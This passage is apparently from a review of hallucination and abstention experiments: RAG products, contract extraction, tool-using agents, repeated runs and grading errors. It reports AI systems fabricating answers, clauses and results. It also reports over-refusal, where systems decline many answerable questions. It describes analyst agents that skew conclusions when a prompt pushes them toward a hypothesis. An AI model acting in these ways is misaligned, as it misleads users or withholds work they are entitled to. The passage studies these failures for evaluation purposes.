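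The paper also reports better figures for Claude Opus 4.7, with 87.5% correct and translation errors halved to 1.7%. But Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had mistranslated the question or given up, and kept Sonnet's results for the other 111. Because only failures were retested, the score could not have fallen below Sonnet's.

EG-VAR did better than Sonnet with tools but no proof when a table contradicted the model's prior knowledge. Ren changed values in real tables, in one case setting Egypt's population to 12. In all three runs, Sonnet looked up Egypt and got 12, looked up Yemen and got 25,252,000, and then answered that Egypt had the larger population. With tools but no proof, Sonnet's answers matched the table on 16 of 20 questions with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle ones. EG-VAR's answers matched it on all 40. EG-VAR also scored 20 out of 20 on the extreme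 changes when Sonnet wrote the goals itself.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed the altered tables on all 40 questions with tools alone, so adding proofs could not improve its result. Sonnet's answer about Egypt contradicted the table but was true in reality, so whether it was a mistake also depends on the definition. A good analyst would have reported that Egypt's listed population of 12 must be an error, whereas EG-VAR certifies that Yemen's population is larger than Egypt's.

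### Which results could have come out otherwise

On GROUND's adversarial questions, replacing Opus with Llama cut correct values from 86% to 25%, but missing filters and broken access rules stayed at zero. A result that depends on the model should change when the model does, so those zeros come from the code, not the model. The same is true of the zero for invented identifiers in Chethan's factories and Ren's guarantee that every verified answer rests on a tool output.

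The experiments' designs also partly determined the rates in the comparison arms. A model that has never seen the station codes or the access rules will get most of them wrong, so a large drop to an enforced zero was nearly certain before either experiment began.

Other results could easily have been different. The three models in *Semantic Layers* could have ignored the document, and GROUND could have failed to match the handwritten reference queries. GROUND's models could also have kept inventing metrics that were missing from the refusal list, as Opus did on three questions. Sonnet could have written formal goals as good as the prepared ones, but its goals were worse, and EG-VAR lost its lead over the baseline.

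The missing comparison for GROUND would take very little extra work. The model writes its first drafts knowing the rules, but before any check has enforced them. Scoring both those drafts and the final answers against the independent reference queries would show how much the checks and revisions add.

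## Experiments with live models on documents and missing evidence

An evaluator can quickly confirm that a database has no column for marketing spending, but it is much harder to confirm that a collection of documents doesn't contain an answer, which might be in a footnote or in a second copy of a report. The model may also have learned the answer in training. A reader needs to know how the evaluator made the questions unanswerable before trusting an abstention rate for document questions.

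### Making a document question unanswerable

The most direct method is to remove the passage that holds the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues copied each maths and science problem and deleted everything before the final question from the copy. Each unanswerable problem then has an answerable version, so a system can't do well on both by always answering or always abstaining.

Removing evidence takes more care when a system searches a large collection. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant with a library of about 68,500 scientific papers. Its developers took 50 questions, each answerable from a single paper, and asked them once with the full library and once with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers. They switched off web access so that the system could not find the missing papers online. An early version of the test still failed because a newly added search index held passages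 from the removed papers.

With the papers in place, the system running Qwen3.8-27B answered 54% of the questions correctly and abstained on 42%. Without them, it answered 4% correctly and abstained on 92%. A 92% abstention rate seems close to ideal when the papers are missing, but the system also declined many of the same questions when the answer was available.

A model can still answer from what it learned in training after the relevant passage is removed. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models answered a large portion of questions correctly even when the supplied text wasn't enough to answer them. An evaluator can avoid this by asking about something that nobody has documented. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used templates to generate documents from a database of made-up facts. Roig asked 35 open models about entities that appear nowhere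 in the documents and about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer is a fabrication, so a program can mark the responses without a language-model judge.

With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested at that length fabricated answers to more than 10%. Overall accuracy predicted fabrication poorly. In one set of runs at the shorter length, GLM 4.5 Air had an overall accuracy of 92% and fabricated answers to 6% of these questions, while Qwen3 235B-A22B had an overall accuracy of 89% and fabricated answers to 23%.

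Evaluators can also supply conflicting passages, such as one giving revenue as $10 million and another giving it as $12 million. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to add contradictions and five other kinds of flaw to answerable items, at three levels of severity. The researchers started with questions that the leading models they tested had answered well, so that later failures would come from the flaw. A human expert checked 180 items from each of the two test sets and accepted 93% of the single-document items and 88% of the multi-document ones, so up to about one item in eight may be faulty.

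A competent model should be able to answer despite the mildest flaws, so refusing those items counts as an error. On the single-document set, GPT-4o, now an old model, answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. It would presumably refuse fewer questions about ordinary documents, since every answerable item in this set contains a slight flaw. A bare refusal is also less useful than a reply that reports both of the conflicting revenue figures and their sources.

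### A plain instruction as the comparison

The cheapest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compares such an instruction with a gate, and with the two together. The gate calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- how far three answers to the same question agree
- how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded
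- what share of the answer's content words appear in the supplied text

It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The full arrangement takes about 22 model calls per question.

The test has 50 items. Ten are answerable, ten have no relevant text, ten have two conflicting sources, ten have related text that lacks the answer, and ten combine an unanswerable question with a demand for a confident reply. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all 50 items.

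| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Instruction and gate | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the combination hallucinates 38 points less than the model with no safeguard, but has the same rate as the model with the instruction alone. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the reductions are 46 points and 2 points. The paper concludes that "near-zero hallucination required combining complementary mechanisms", but the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contradict this.

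The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each abstain on one of the ten answerable items, and combining it with the gate did not remove this false abstention. With the gate alone, both models answered all ten correctly, but the gate let through 70% of the items with conflicting sources for each model. In those cases the model consistently answered from one source, so its answers agreed with each other and their words appeared in the text. The lowest values the paper gives for the three scores on these items are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which average 0.46, just enough to pass.

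A second test, with 100 general-knowledge questions and no supplied text, supports the gate more strongly. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions when instructed to, while the gate blocked all 100 answers. However, a reply counts as an abstention only if it begins with the word "ABSTAIN", so "I don't know" is scored as a hallucination. This may explain some of GPT-3.5-turbo's 38 failures. It also helps explain why all three models scored 100% for hallucination without a safeguard, since nobody had told them to use that word.

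GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions with the instruction alone, but on only 98 with both the instruction and the gate. Adding a gate can't make the model answer a question on which it would otherwise abstain, so this difference must come from random variation between runs. It is as large as the two-point improvement from adding the gate to GPT-3.5-turbo in the first test.

To measure what a gate contributes, a developer should therefore test the model with the instruction alone and with both the instruction and the gate. A developer who compares against an uninstructed model will credit the gate with improvements that the one-sentence instruction could have produced. The instruction worked here, but the paper tested only one wording on three old OpenAI models, so it may not work elsewhere.

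### Knowledge-gap canaries

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) found that an instruction to decline had much less effect on one of the products they tested. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. They compared three commercial RAG products and a model without documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They disclose this and have published the responses and grades so that others can recalculate the results.

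The test used 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The authors collected one web document per question and loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 didn't contain the answer. They kept those questions as "knowledge-gap canaries", to which the correct response is to decline. The gaps were accidental, which is why there are so few. Each product received every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product.

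A right answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so answering was worthwhile only with at least 80% confidence. The products were not given the scoring rule. Any answer to a canary scored −4, even if it was true, because nothing in the documents supported it. The false abstention rates in this table are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Product | Model | Right answers | False abstention rate | Canaries answered | Mean score |
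|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | about 2% | 12 of 54 | 0.862 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | near 0% | 53 of 54 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | about 10% | 9 of 54 | 0.767 |

GPT-5.4 without documents answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and scored −1.933. The three products were right in 97% to 98% of the answers they gave, so they differed mainly in when they declined. Gemini had the highest accuracy and answered nearly every canary, getting 33 right. The authors expect that a product that does this would fabricate answers about a company's private documents, where the model has no memory to draw on, but they didn't test that. OpenAI's product and CustomGPT.ai's differed by only one question in 18 on canaries, which is too little to separate them.

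The products didn't all get the same instructions. The study prompted OpenAI's and Gemini's products to rely on the documents and gave them a set phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a prompt with each request, so its product never received the instruction to decline, yet it declined most often. Gemini's product received the instruction but almost never followed it. The products also use different models and search methods, so the study can't show which of these factors caused the difference in how often they declined.

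The rule for canaries affects one of the rankings. OpenAI's product comes first at every penalty tried, from 1 to 9 points. At 9 points, the authors' own product, CustomGPT.ai, overtakes Gemini's by 0.645 to 0.588. If true answers to canaries earned a point like any other true answer, Gemini's would stay ahead, by about 0.70 to about 0.67. CustomGPT.ai moves up only because the scoring penalizes a true but unsupported answer as much as a false one. Both are hallucinations as defined here, but they don't do the same harm.

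### Tracing a failure to its cause

Do Rosario and colleagues also tried to find out why the products failed. They attributed a failure to retrieval if the retrieved text lacked the answer, and to generation if the text contained the answer but the system didn't use it. The remaining possibility was that the judge had graded the response wrongly.

In pilot runs, the retrieved text contained the answer in one third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, so a better search would not have fixed those failures. One part of the paper describes all of them as abstentions, but another says that the system "abstained or answered incorrectly", so the share due to excessive caution is uncertain.

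For the main test, the authors knew only whether a product had returned any sources, and OpenAI's product didn't provide comparable data. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that the documents could answer, and 258 of those replies had no citations. The authors infer that the product declines when its search finds nothing. That may be right, but a refusal might also lack citations because it makes no claim that needs one. Checking the search results would show whether the inference is correct.

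Wrong answers usually came with sources. Excluding the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with sources attached, and Gemini's gave 70, all with sources attached. A gate that only checked whether an answer had a source would have caught about one of these 134 wrong answers.

### Missing clauses in contracts

Contracts provide unanswerable questions without any editing, because a lawyer may look for a clause that a particular contract doesn't have. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gave four models the full text of 510 commercial contracts and asked them to extract 41 types of clause from each, or mark a clause as absent. It used existing expert annotations to distinguish three kinds of error: a fabricated clause, a missed clause, and a content error, in which the model finds a real clause but gets its content wrong.

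| Model | Absent clauses fabricated | Present clauses missed | Content errors among detected clauses | Content errors and fabrications among all reported clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 63.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of content errors. When fabricated clauses are also counted, it had the highest error rate, because it reported clauses that weren't in the documents far more often than the other models. It also missed the fewest real clauses, so a lawyer who plans to check every extracted clause might still prefer it.

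The breakdown by clause type shows larger differences than either total. Among the clauses they detected, all four models got the content wrong in 65% to 74% of those about amounts and obligations, but in only 29% to 35% of those about dates and durations. A firm that tracks expiry dates would therefore see far fewer errors than the overall rate of about 52%, and one that checks liability caps would see far more. Llama-3.3-70B fabricated the fewest clauses, but it missed 53% of the clauses about amounts and correctly reported only 12% of all clauses about amounts.

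The total also doesn't show the direction of the errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same rate of content errors, but GPT-5.2 added a condition that the contract doesn't contain in 21% of its errors, while Qwen left one out in 24% of its errors. Reviewers can catch an added condition more easily because they can look for it in the contract. For each of the four models, 62% to 71% of errors were about the scope of a clause and had no clear direction.

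The high error rates partly reflect strict grading. A single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked an extraction wrong if it omitted any exception or condition in the reference, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones. A model has more chances to fail when extracting an obligation with three exceptions than when extracting a date. This standard is reasonable if the lawyer needs every exception, but a 70% error rate doesn't imply that 70% of the extractions were useless.

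Yadav and Gurugubelli then tested a safeguard on 120 of the contracts. Copies of a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, challenged and defended each extraction before another copy made the final decision. Fabricated clauses fell from 524 to 287, while content errors barely changed, from 642 to 641. The combined total fell 20%, almost entirely because there were fewer fabrications. The system also missed slightly fewer real clauses, so it didn't reduce fabrication simply by reporting less. The test was run only once and didn't compare the safeguard with a simpler one, such as an instruction to check each clause again.

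### A broad and a narrow hallucination rate

*CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports two hallucination rates for the same responses. The system requires citations and compares each sentence with the passage it cites. A sentence passes if at least 10% of its words appear in the passage or if its similarity in meaning to the passage scores at least 0.40. If a sentence fails, the model rewrites the answer once, and if the rewrite also fails, the system declines to answer. The word test is lenient. The seven-word sentence "Revenue rose because of the spring campaign" could pass by citing any passage that contains the word "revenue".

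The broad rate counts responses that are incorrect, claim too much or don't match the benchmark's reference. The narrow rate counts only responses with claims that the cited evidence doesn't support. The two rates are separate because a short, well-supported answer can fail to match a reference that is a long policy passage. The experiments tested the system on 200 questions about privacy policies from PrivacyQA and 50 questions from CUAD, the contract collection that *LegalHalluLens* also uses.

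| | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Broad hallucination rate | 22% | 26% |
| Narrow hallucination rate | 0% | 6% |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 76% | 92% |
| Answerable questions refused | 19% | 56% |

The narrow hallucination rate on PrivacyQA is 0%, but the published percentages imply that 34 of the questions were unanswerable and that the system answered eight of them. None of the eight counts as a hallucination in the narrow sense, because the system's own criteria found no unsupported claims. The authors note that the system has difficulty telling partial evidence from sufficient evidence, and the narrow rate doesn't measure that failure.

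The broad rate may be too high. The system's accuracy on PrivacyQA was 68.5%, so 63 responses were inaccurate. If these include the 31 false refusals, at most 32 were wrong answers. But a rate of 22% means 44 responses, so the broad rate seems to include either some refusals or some responses that were scored as accurate.

In a separate test on housing-law documents, Barua and colleagues switched the check off. Hallucination rose from 0% to 18.6%, and the share of correct, evidence-based answers fell from 98.3% to 8.7%. But with the check on, fewer than 1% of questions triggered a rewrite, so almost every first draft had passed. Removing a check that rarely intervenes shouldn't cause such a large drop in correct answers. Either something else also changed between the two arms, or the scoring depended on the check.

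The system refused 14 of the 25 answerable contract questions, although its search had found the relevant text every time. The prompt instructs the model to decline when evidence is insufficient, so the refusals could come from that instruction or from the check. Only the housing-law questions were also run with the check off, so the contract results can't show whether to loosen the instruction or the check.

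## Production queries, tool-using agents and repeated runs

A manager who asks about first-quarter revenue has no reference answer to check the reply against. The system may take a dozen steps to produce that reply and may give a different one the next day. Tests that use real users' questions, long runs or repeated questions are closer to these conditions than the experiments on databases and documents, but their results are harder to interpret.

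### Questions from real users

Eswaran and colleagues collected questions that people had asked a working cryptocurrency assistant. They removed near-duplicates and anything a model could answer without tools, which left 198 questions, such as "Are ETH whales accumulating today?" (A whale is an investor with very large holdings.) Five models answered each question once, using live market data and web searches. Because the filtering removed the easy questions, the results don't give an error rate for the assistant's ordinary traffic.

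Crypto prices change by the hour, so the researchers could not write reference answers. A language model checked each claim against the tool outputs, and a language-model judge scored each response from 1 to 10 for relevance, depth, freshness and consistency. People who know crypto markets then identified seven kinds of failure that, according to the paper, neither method catches reliably. The table shows the percentage of responses in which a language-model classifier found each kind. The last row gives the percentage of claims that no tool output supported.

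| | GPT OSS 120B | GLM 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated, or no date given | 14.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| Conflict between sources left unresolved | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Contradicts itself | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Overconfident prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Risk or mechanism left out | 16.7 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
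| Question misread or partly answered | 10.1 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| Facts listed without analysis | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabricated claims, of all claims | 5.49 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The first four kinds can make an answer false or unsupported, so they can be hallucinations in the sense used here. Checking individual claims misses many of these errors. For example, last month's price passes the check if a tool returned it, and a response that ignores a conflicting price may contain no unsupported claim.

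This affects which model looks best. GLM 4.7 had the lowest rate of fabricated claims, slightly below GPT-5.2's. But at least 13.6% of GLM's responses had one of the first four failures, compared with at most 12.1% of GPT-5.2's. (The exact shares depend on how often one response had several failures.)

The judge's scores were a poor guide to individual responses. Experts also scored responses from one model, and their agreement with the judge was between 0.35 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Averages also hide occasional failures. GPT-5.2 averaged 9.57 out of 10 for relevance, although it misread the question or answered only part of it in about one in ten responses.

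The classifier did better, with an accuracy of 93.45% against human labels. But each kind of failure appears in only about 7% of responses on average. If the accuracy figure counts every combination of response and failure type, a classifier that never reported a failure would also score about 93% on responses like these. The frequencies in the table are therefore rough estimates.

Eswaran and colleagues also tried three changes to the system: preferring structured data to web pages, adding dates to the prompt, and giving extra instructions for some tasks. The judge's scores rose for the stronger models and fell on several measures for the weaker ones. These scores don't establish whether outdated figures or fabricated claims became less common. Neither the scores nor the seven failure types cover abstention.

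A customer-support agent has an easier task because a help article often contains the answer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe an agent that searches such articles and follows a prompt that software keeps improving by generating many versions, scoring them, and combining and altering the best. In a simulation, the team replayed 100 past support interactions to this agent and three simpler ones, several times each, with a live model writing new answers. GPT-4.1 marked an answer as hallucinated if the retrieved articles didn't support every factual claim in it.

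The simpler agents hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of answers, and the full agent in fewer than 0.1%. The full agent also answered more inquiries completely (87.8%, compared with 75% to 79% for the others), so it didn't avoid hallucinations by saying less.

The drop is probably real, but the 0.1% figure is much more precise than the test allows. Repeated answers to the same 100 interactions reveal little about questions outside that set. GPT-4.1, the judge, also supplies scores that the software uses to choose prompts, which gave the full agent an advantage that the simpler agents may not have had. In a check on 100 support chats, the automatic evaluation matched human labels 87% of the time. The judge could therefore easily have missed a few hallucinations, which would be enough to change a rate this low.

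Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to constraints that make the agent rely on retrieved articles instead of the model's memory. In some of the document experiments, a one-sentence instruction was enough to do this. Giving a simple agent the same constraints would show how much the rest of the system adds.

In a two-week live test, LinkedIn also randomly assigned users to the old or the new agent. The share of product and technical questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations completed without one rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. Each comparison included tens of thousands of conversations, so these increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. On 356 labelled decisions, the share of conversations sent to the right human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%.

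None of these measures is a hallucination rate. A customer who believes a false answer doesn't ask for a human, so the conversation counts as resolved. Live traffic also includes questions about recent product changes, where an agent may faithfully repeat an outdated article. The company could check the simulation's result by having people label a random sample of live conversations. If the old agent hallucinated about 5% of the time and the new one 0.1%, samples of 1,000 conversations from each would contain about 50 hallucinations and one, respectively.

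### Conversations and citations

Users often ask follow-up questions, and a false statement in the first answer can carry over into the next. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

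A language-model judge then splits the answers into separate claims, searches for each source, and reads the full text where it can. It makes two checks:

- whether the source exists and the citation describes it correctly
- whether the source supports the claim

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, so the claim passes the first check. But the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim fails the second.

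Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the best result among the systems tested. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Search is much more effective on short factual questions, where GPT-5 reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. On specialised subjects, search can find a real paper, but the model may still cite it for a detail it doesn't contain.

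The 30-point difference for Opus is only loosely a hallucination delta. The opening questions were the same with and without search, but the simulated user wrote each follow-up in response to the preceding answers, so the second and third questions could differ. Comparing only the first answers would avoid this problem but would miss the errors that build up later. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rose in later turns and attribute the rise to earlier mistakes.

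The average also combines two kinds of rate. For the first three subjects, the rate is the share of checked claims that failed. The extractor keeps only claims that come with a source, so a model could lower this rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited. Because programming answers seldom cite sources, the judge instead checks each answer as a whole for invented packages, functions or arguments.

On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source exists and 87.9% of the time on whether it supports the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. The judge's errors are too small to explain a drop from 60% to 30%, but they could change the ranking of two systems whose scores are a few points apart.

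### Long runs and single steps

An agent's run can branch at every step, so two models given the same task may never face the same difficult situation. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid this by starting each model from the same saved points in earlier runs. They looked through agents' runs on existing tests for situations that often lead to hallucination, and saved the instructions, the history and the current screen or tool output from just before the risky step. Each model chooses the next action from there, and a language-model judge assesses it.

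In one snapshot, an agent has to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. It has written to Mike Chen and tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat is still on the screen. An agent that assumes the click worked will send Mark's password to Mike. In another case, a colleague asks how long some work will take, and the agent replies "1-2 weeks", although the answer isn't in its instructions or history.

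The benchmark covers six such situations, including impossible goals, unclear instructions and distracting pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues count an action as hallucinated only if it conflicts with the instructions, the history or what the agent can currently observe. Clicking a button that isn't on the page therefore counts as a hallucination, but opening the wrong page because of poor planning is only an error.

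An evaluator testing an AI analyst could freeze a run just after a revenue query has returned no rows, then count how often the model reports the missing data, tries another query or invents a figure. The evaluator could test every model in the same situation and repeat the test 100 times without waiting for a query to fail or connecting to a real database. The earlier steps come from a recording, but the model still generates its next action live.

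However, a test of this kind doesn't measure how often the situation arises. Suppose the model invents a figure in 40% of trials from the frozen moment, but only 5% of full runs include a failed query, with just one in each. The model will then invent a figure in 2% of full runs. If the developer improves the database connection so that only 1% of runs include a failed query, that rate falls to 0.4%, but the frozen test still gives 40%.

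A single step also can't show whether the agent would notice and correct its mistake later. And the model has to continue from a history that another agent may have written, including mistakes the model might not have made. A frozen test suits a safeguard that acts at one known point, such as an instruction on what to do after an empty result, but a safeguard that changes the agent's earlier behaviour has to be tested in full runs.

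When a full run goes wrong, the developer has to find the step responsible. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this from the record of a run. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Its 693 runs average 7.6 steps, and 443 end in a wrong answer.

| | Responsible step found, all errors | Responsible step found, tool-use errors |
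|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 35.7% | 11.6% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 7.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 13 models. Tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to locate, and GPT-5 did worse than random choice on them. The 11.6% in the paper's summary is the average score of the five proprietary models on these errors, though it could be read as the best model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of the five, 19.4%.

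GPT-5 also did worse on longer runs, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with 11 or more. The models even had trouble deciding whether a run had ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for calling every run wrong.

These scores underestimate how well the models would do on ordinary failures. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every run and discarded the runs on which all four agreed, so the obvious cases are missing. The models are also from 2025. But the poor results on tool use don't seem to be due to unclear cases. Before discussing their differences, the human annotators agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of the tool-use runs, more than for any other kind of task. They had the correct answer and a worked solution, which a developer investigating a production failure usually lacks.

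An AI analyst depends on tool calls, so a developer who relies on a model to explain the analyst's failures may correct the wrong step. Fixed checks like GROUND's will be more reliable for errors that code can detect.

### The same question, asked again

Most of the experiments so far ran each question once, so their results include an unknown amount of luck. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs, using 4,705 runs of seven models on three simulated tasks. The agents decided how to handle suspicious transactions, trade proposals and faulty data records, with 50 cases of each. Khatchadourian set the models' temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from their choice of words, but most still changed some decisions from one run to the next.

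In this table, "consistent" is the share of cases in which every run reached the same decision, and "right" is the share in which the most common decision across runs was correct. The table includes only models that used the tools. The second column, calculated from the answer keys, shows how a program would score if it always gave the most common correct decision.

| Task | Same decision every time | Most consistent model | Most accurate model |
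|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious transactions | 50% right | Qwen 2.5 7B: 100% consistent, 38% right | Claude Opus 4.5: 72% consistent, 69% right |
| Proposed trades | 50% right | Qwen 2.5 7B: 100% consistent, 20% right | Claude Sonnet 4: 86% consistent, 67% right |
| Faulty data records | 60% right | Qwen 2.5 7B: 94% consistent, 42% right (Gemini 2.0 Flash was equally consistent) | GPT-OSS 20B: 84% consistent, 43% right |

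Qwen was consistent largely because it favored one answer in each task. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the suspicious transactions and "modify" for 82% of the trades, whatever the details. On the data records, every model did worse than a program that always chose the automatic fix.

Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. This is only weak evidence that consistency and accuracy are unrelated, because the interval includes moderate correlations in both directions and two combinations covered only two cases each. The table gives stronger evidence that a consistent agent can be wrong most of the time.

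An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between consistency and faithfulness to the retrieved evidence. That result came from reconstructed data, and Khatchadourian now describes it as an artefact of simulation. The new runs measured accuracy rather than faithfulness, so they don't show whether consistent agents make fewer unsupported claims.

Khatchadourian argues that regulated companies should require consistency first, because nobody can validate the accuracy of an agent that keeps changing its decisions. This is reasonable if a regulator may demand that the agent reproduce a particular decision. But the claim about measurement is too strong, because an evaluator can estimate an inconsistent agent's average error rate by running it more times. Agents also often reached the same decision through different tool calls. On the suspicious transactions, Claude Opus 4.5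 reached the same decision every time in 72% of cases, but made exactly the same tool calls in only 44%.

Each of those cases has one correct decision, but many analytical questions have several defensible answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows how far apart these answers can be. In the study, four models analysed three datasets in 4,946 runs. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. Each run received the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate, so the agents had less to interpret than they would in an ordinary business question.

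An AI auditor then read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The 3,303 runs that passed still gave conflicting results. On the television question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from choices that a human statistician might also make, such as which variables to control for, which kind of regression to use and whether to combine survey years.

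The wording of the prompt also influenced the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between prompts that described it as implausible and prompts that openly encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The audit reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

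The overall spread combines differences between models, prompts and repeated runs, so a company that uses one model with one prompt would presumably see less. The audit is also an imperfect filter, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have made fewer mistakes as an analyst, but it may also have favoured analyses like its own as the auditor.

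These results make the hallucination rate harder to interpret. Two runs can produce reports of opposite effects even when every figure matches the calculations in its own run. An evaluator who compares reports with a single reference answer would mark many defensible analyses wrong, while one who checks only whether the calculations support each report would pass both contradictory reports. A manager who received both would have good reason to distrust the system, even if its measured hallucination rate was zero.

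More detailed instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In a further test on the referee data, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one human research team and let them depart from it with good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. A company could similarly specify the comparison period, the exclusions and the method along with the definition of revenue.

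Answers from public chatbots can also vary for reasons outside the tester's control. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency only "in a handful of cases".

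More often, it found recurring errors. Some answers presented old information as current, and others described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. Asking again might not reveal such an error, because the chatbot may make it every time. When an answer changes over ten weeks, the cause could be chance, a new version of the model or a new web page in its search results.

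## Errors in grading and sampling

A measured difference in hallucination rates can be wrong because the judge mislabels answers or because the test questions happen to be unusually easy or hard. Adding questions makes an unrepresentative set less likely, but a judge that wrongly flags 5% of hallucination-free answers will keep doing so however many it grades.

### What each judge misses

A grading program with fixed rules gives the same reply the same verdict every time and takes almost no compute, but it detects only what its author anticipated. In the document experiments, one such rule scored "I don't know" as a hallucination because the reply didn't begin with "ABSTAIN". If the grading rules are also the gate's checks, as in GROUND, the program misses any error the gate misses.

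Automatic scorers can give good answers poor scores. Norman and colleagues collected 64 questions about voting rules and medical symptoms, and ran answers from experts and GPT-3.5 Turbo through an automatic scorer. On three measures of overlap with the expert's wording, where 1 means identical, the model's answers about voting scored between 0.01 and 0.16, but a correct paraphrase could score as low. The scorer also gave a physician's answers a worse overall hallucination score than the model's, mainly because they contained more factual claims. The physician, who told the researchers he would cite "med school" if he had to cite something, also gave no sources.

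Human graders can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree when the question is vague. When Jung and Gonen asked two people to rate how plausible the invented terms in PHANTOMBENCH looked, the raters' agreement was 0.06, barely better than chance. People also can't judge facts they don't know. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided that problem by asking language models for a biography of himself and checking every statement himself, but nobody else can repeat the grading with the same authority.

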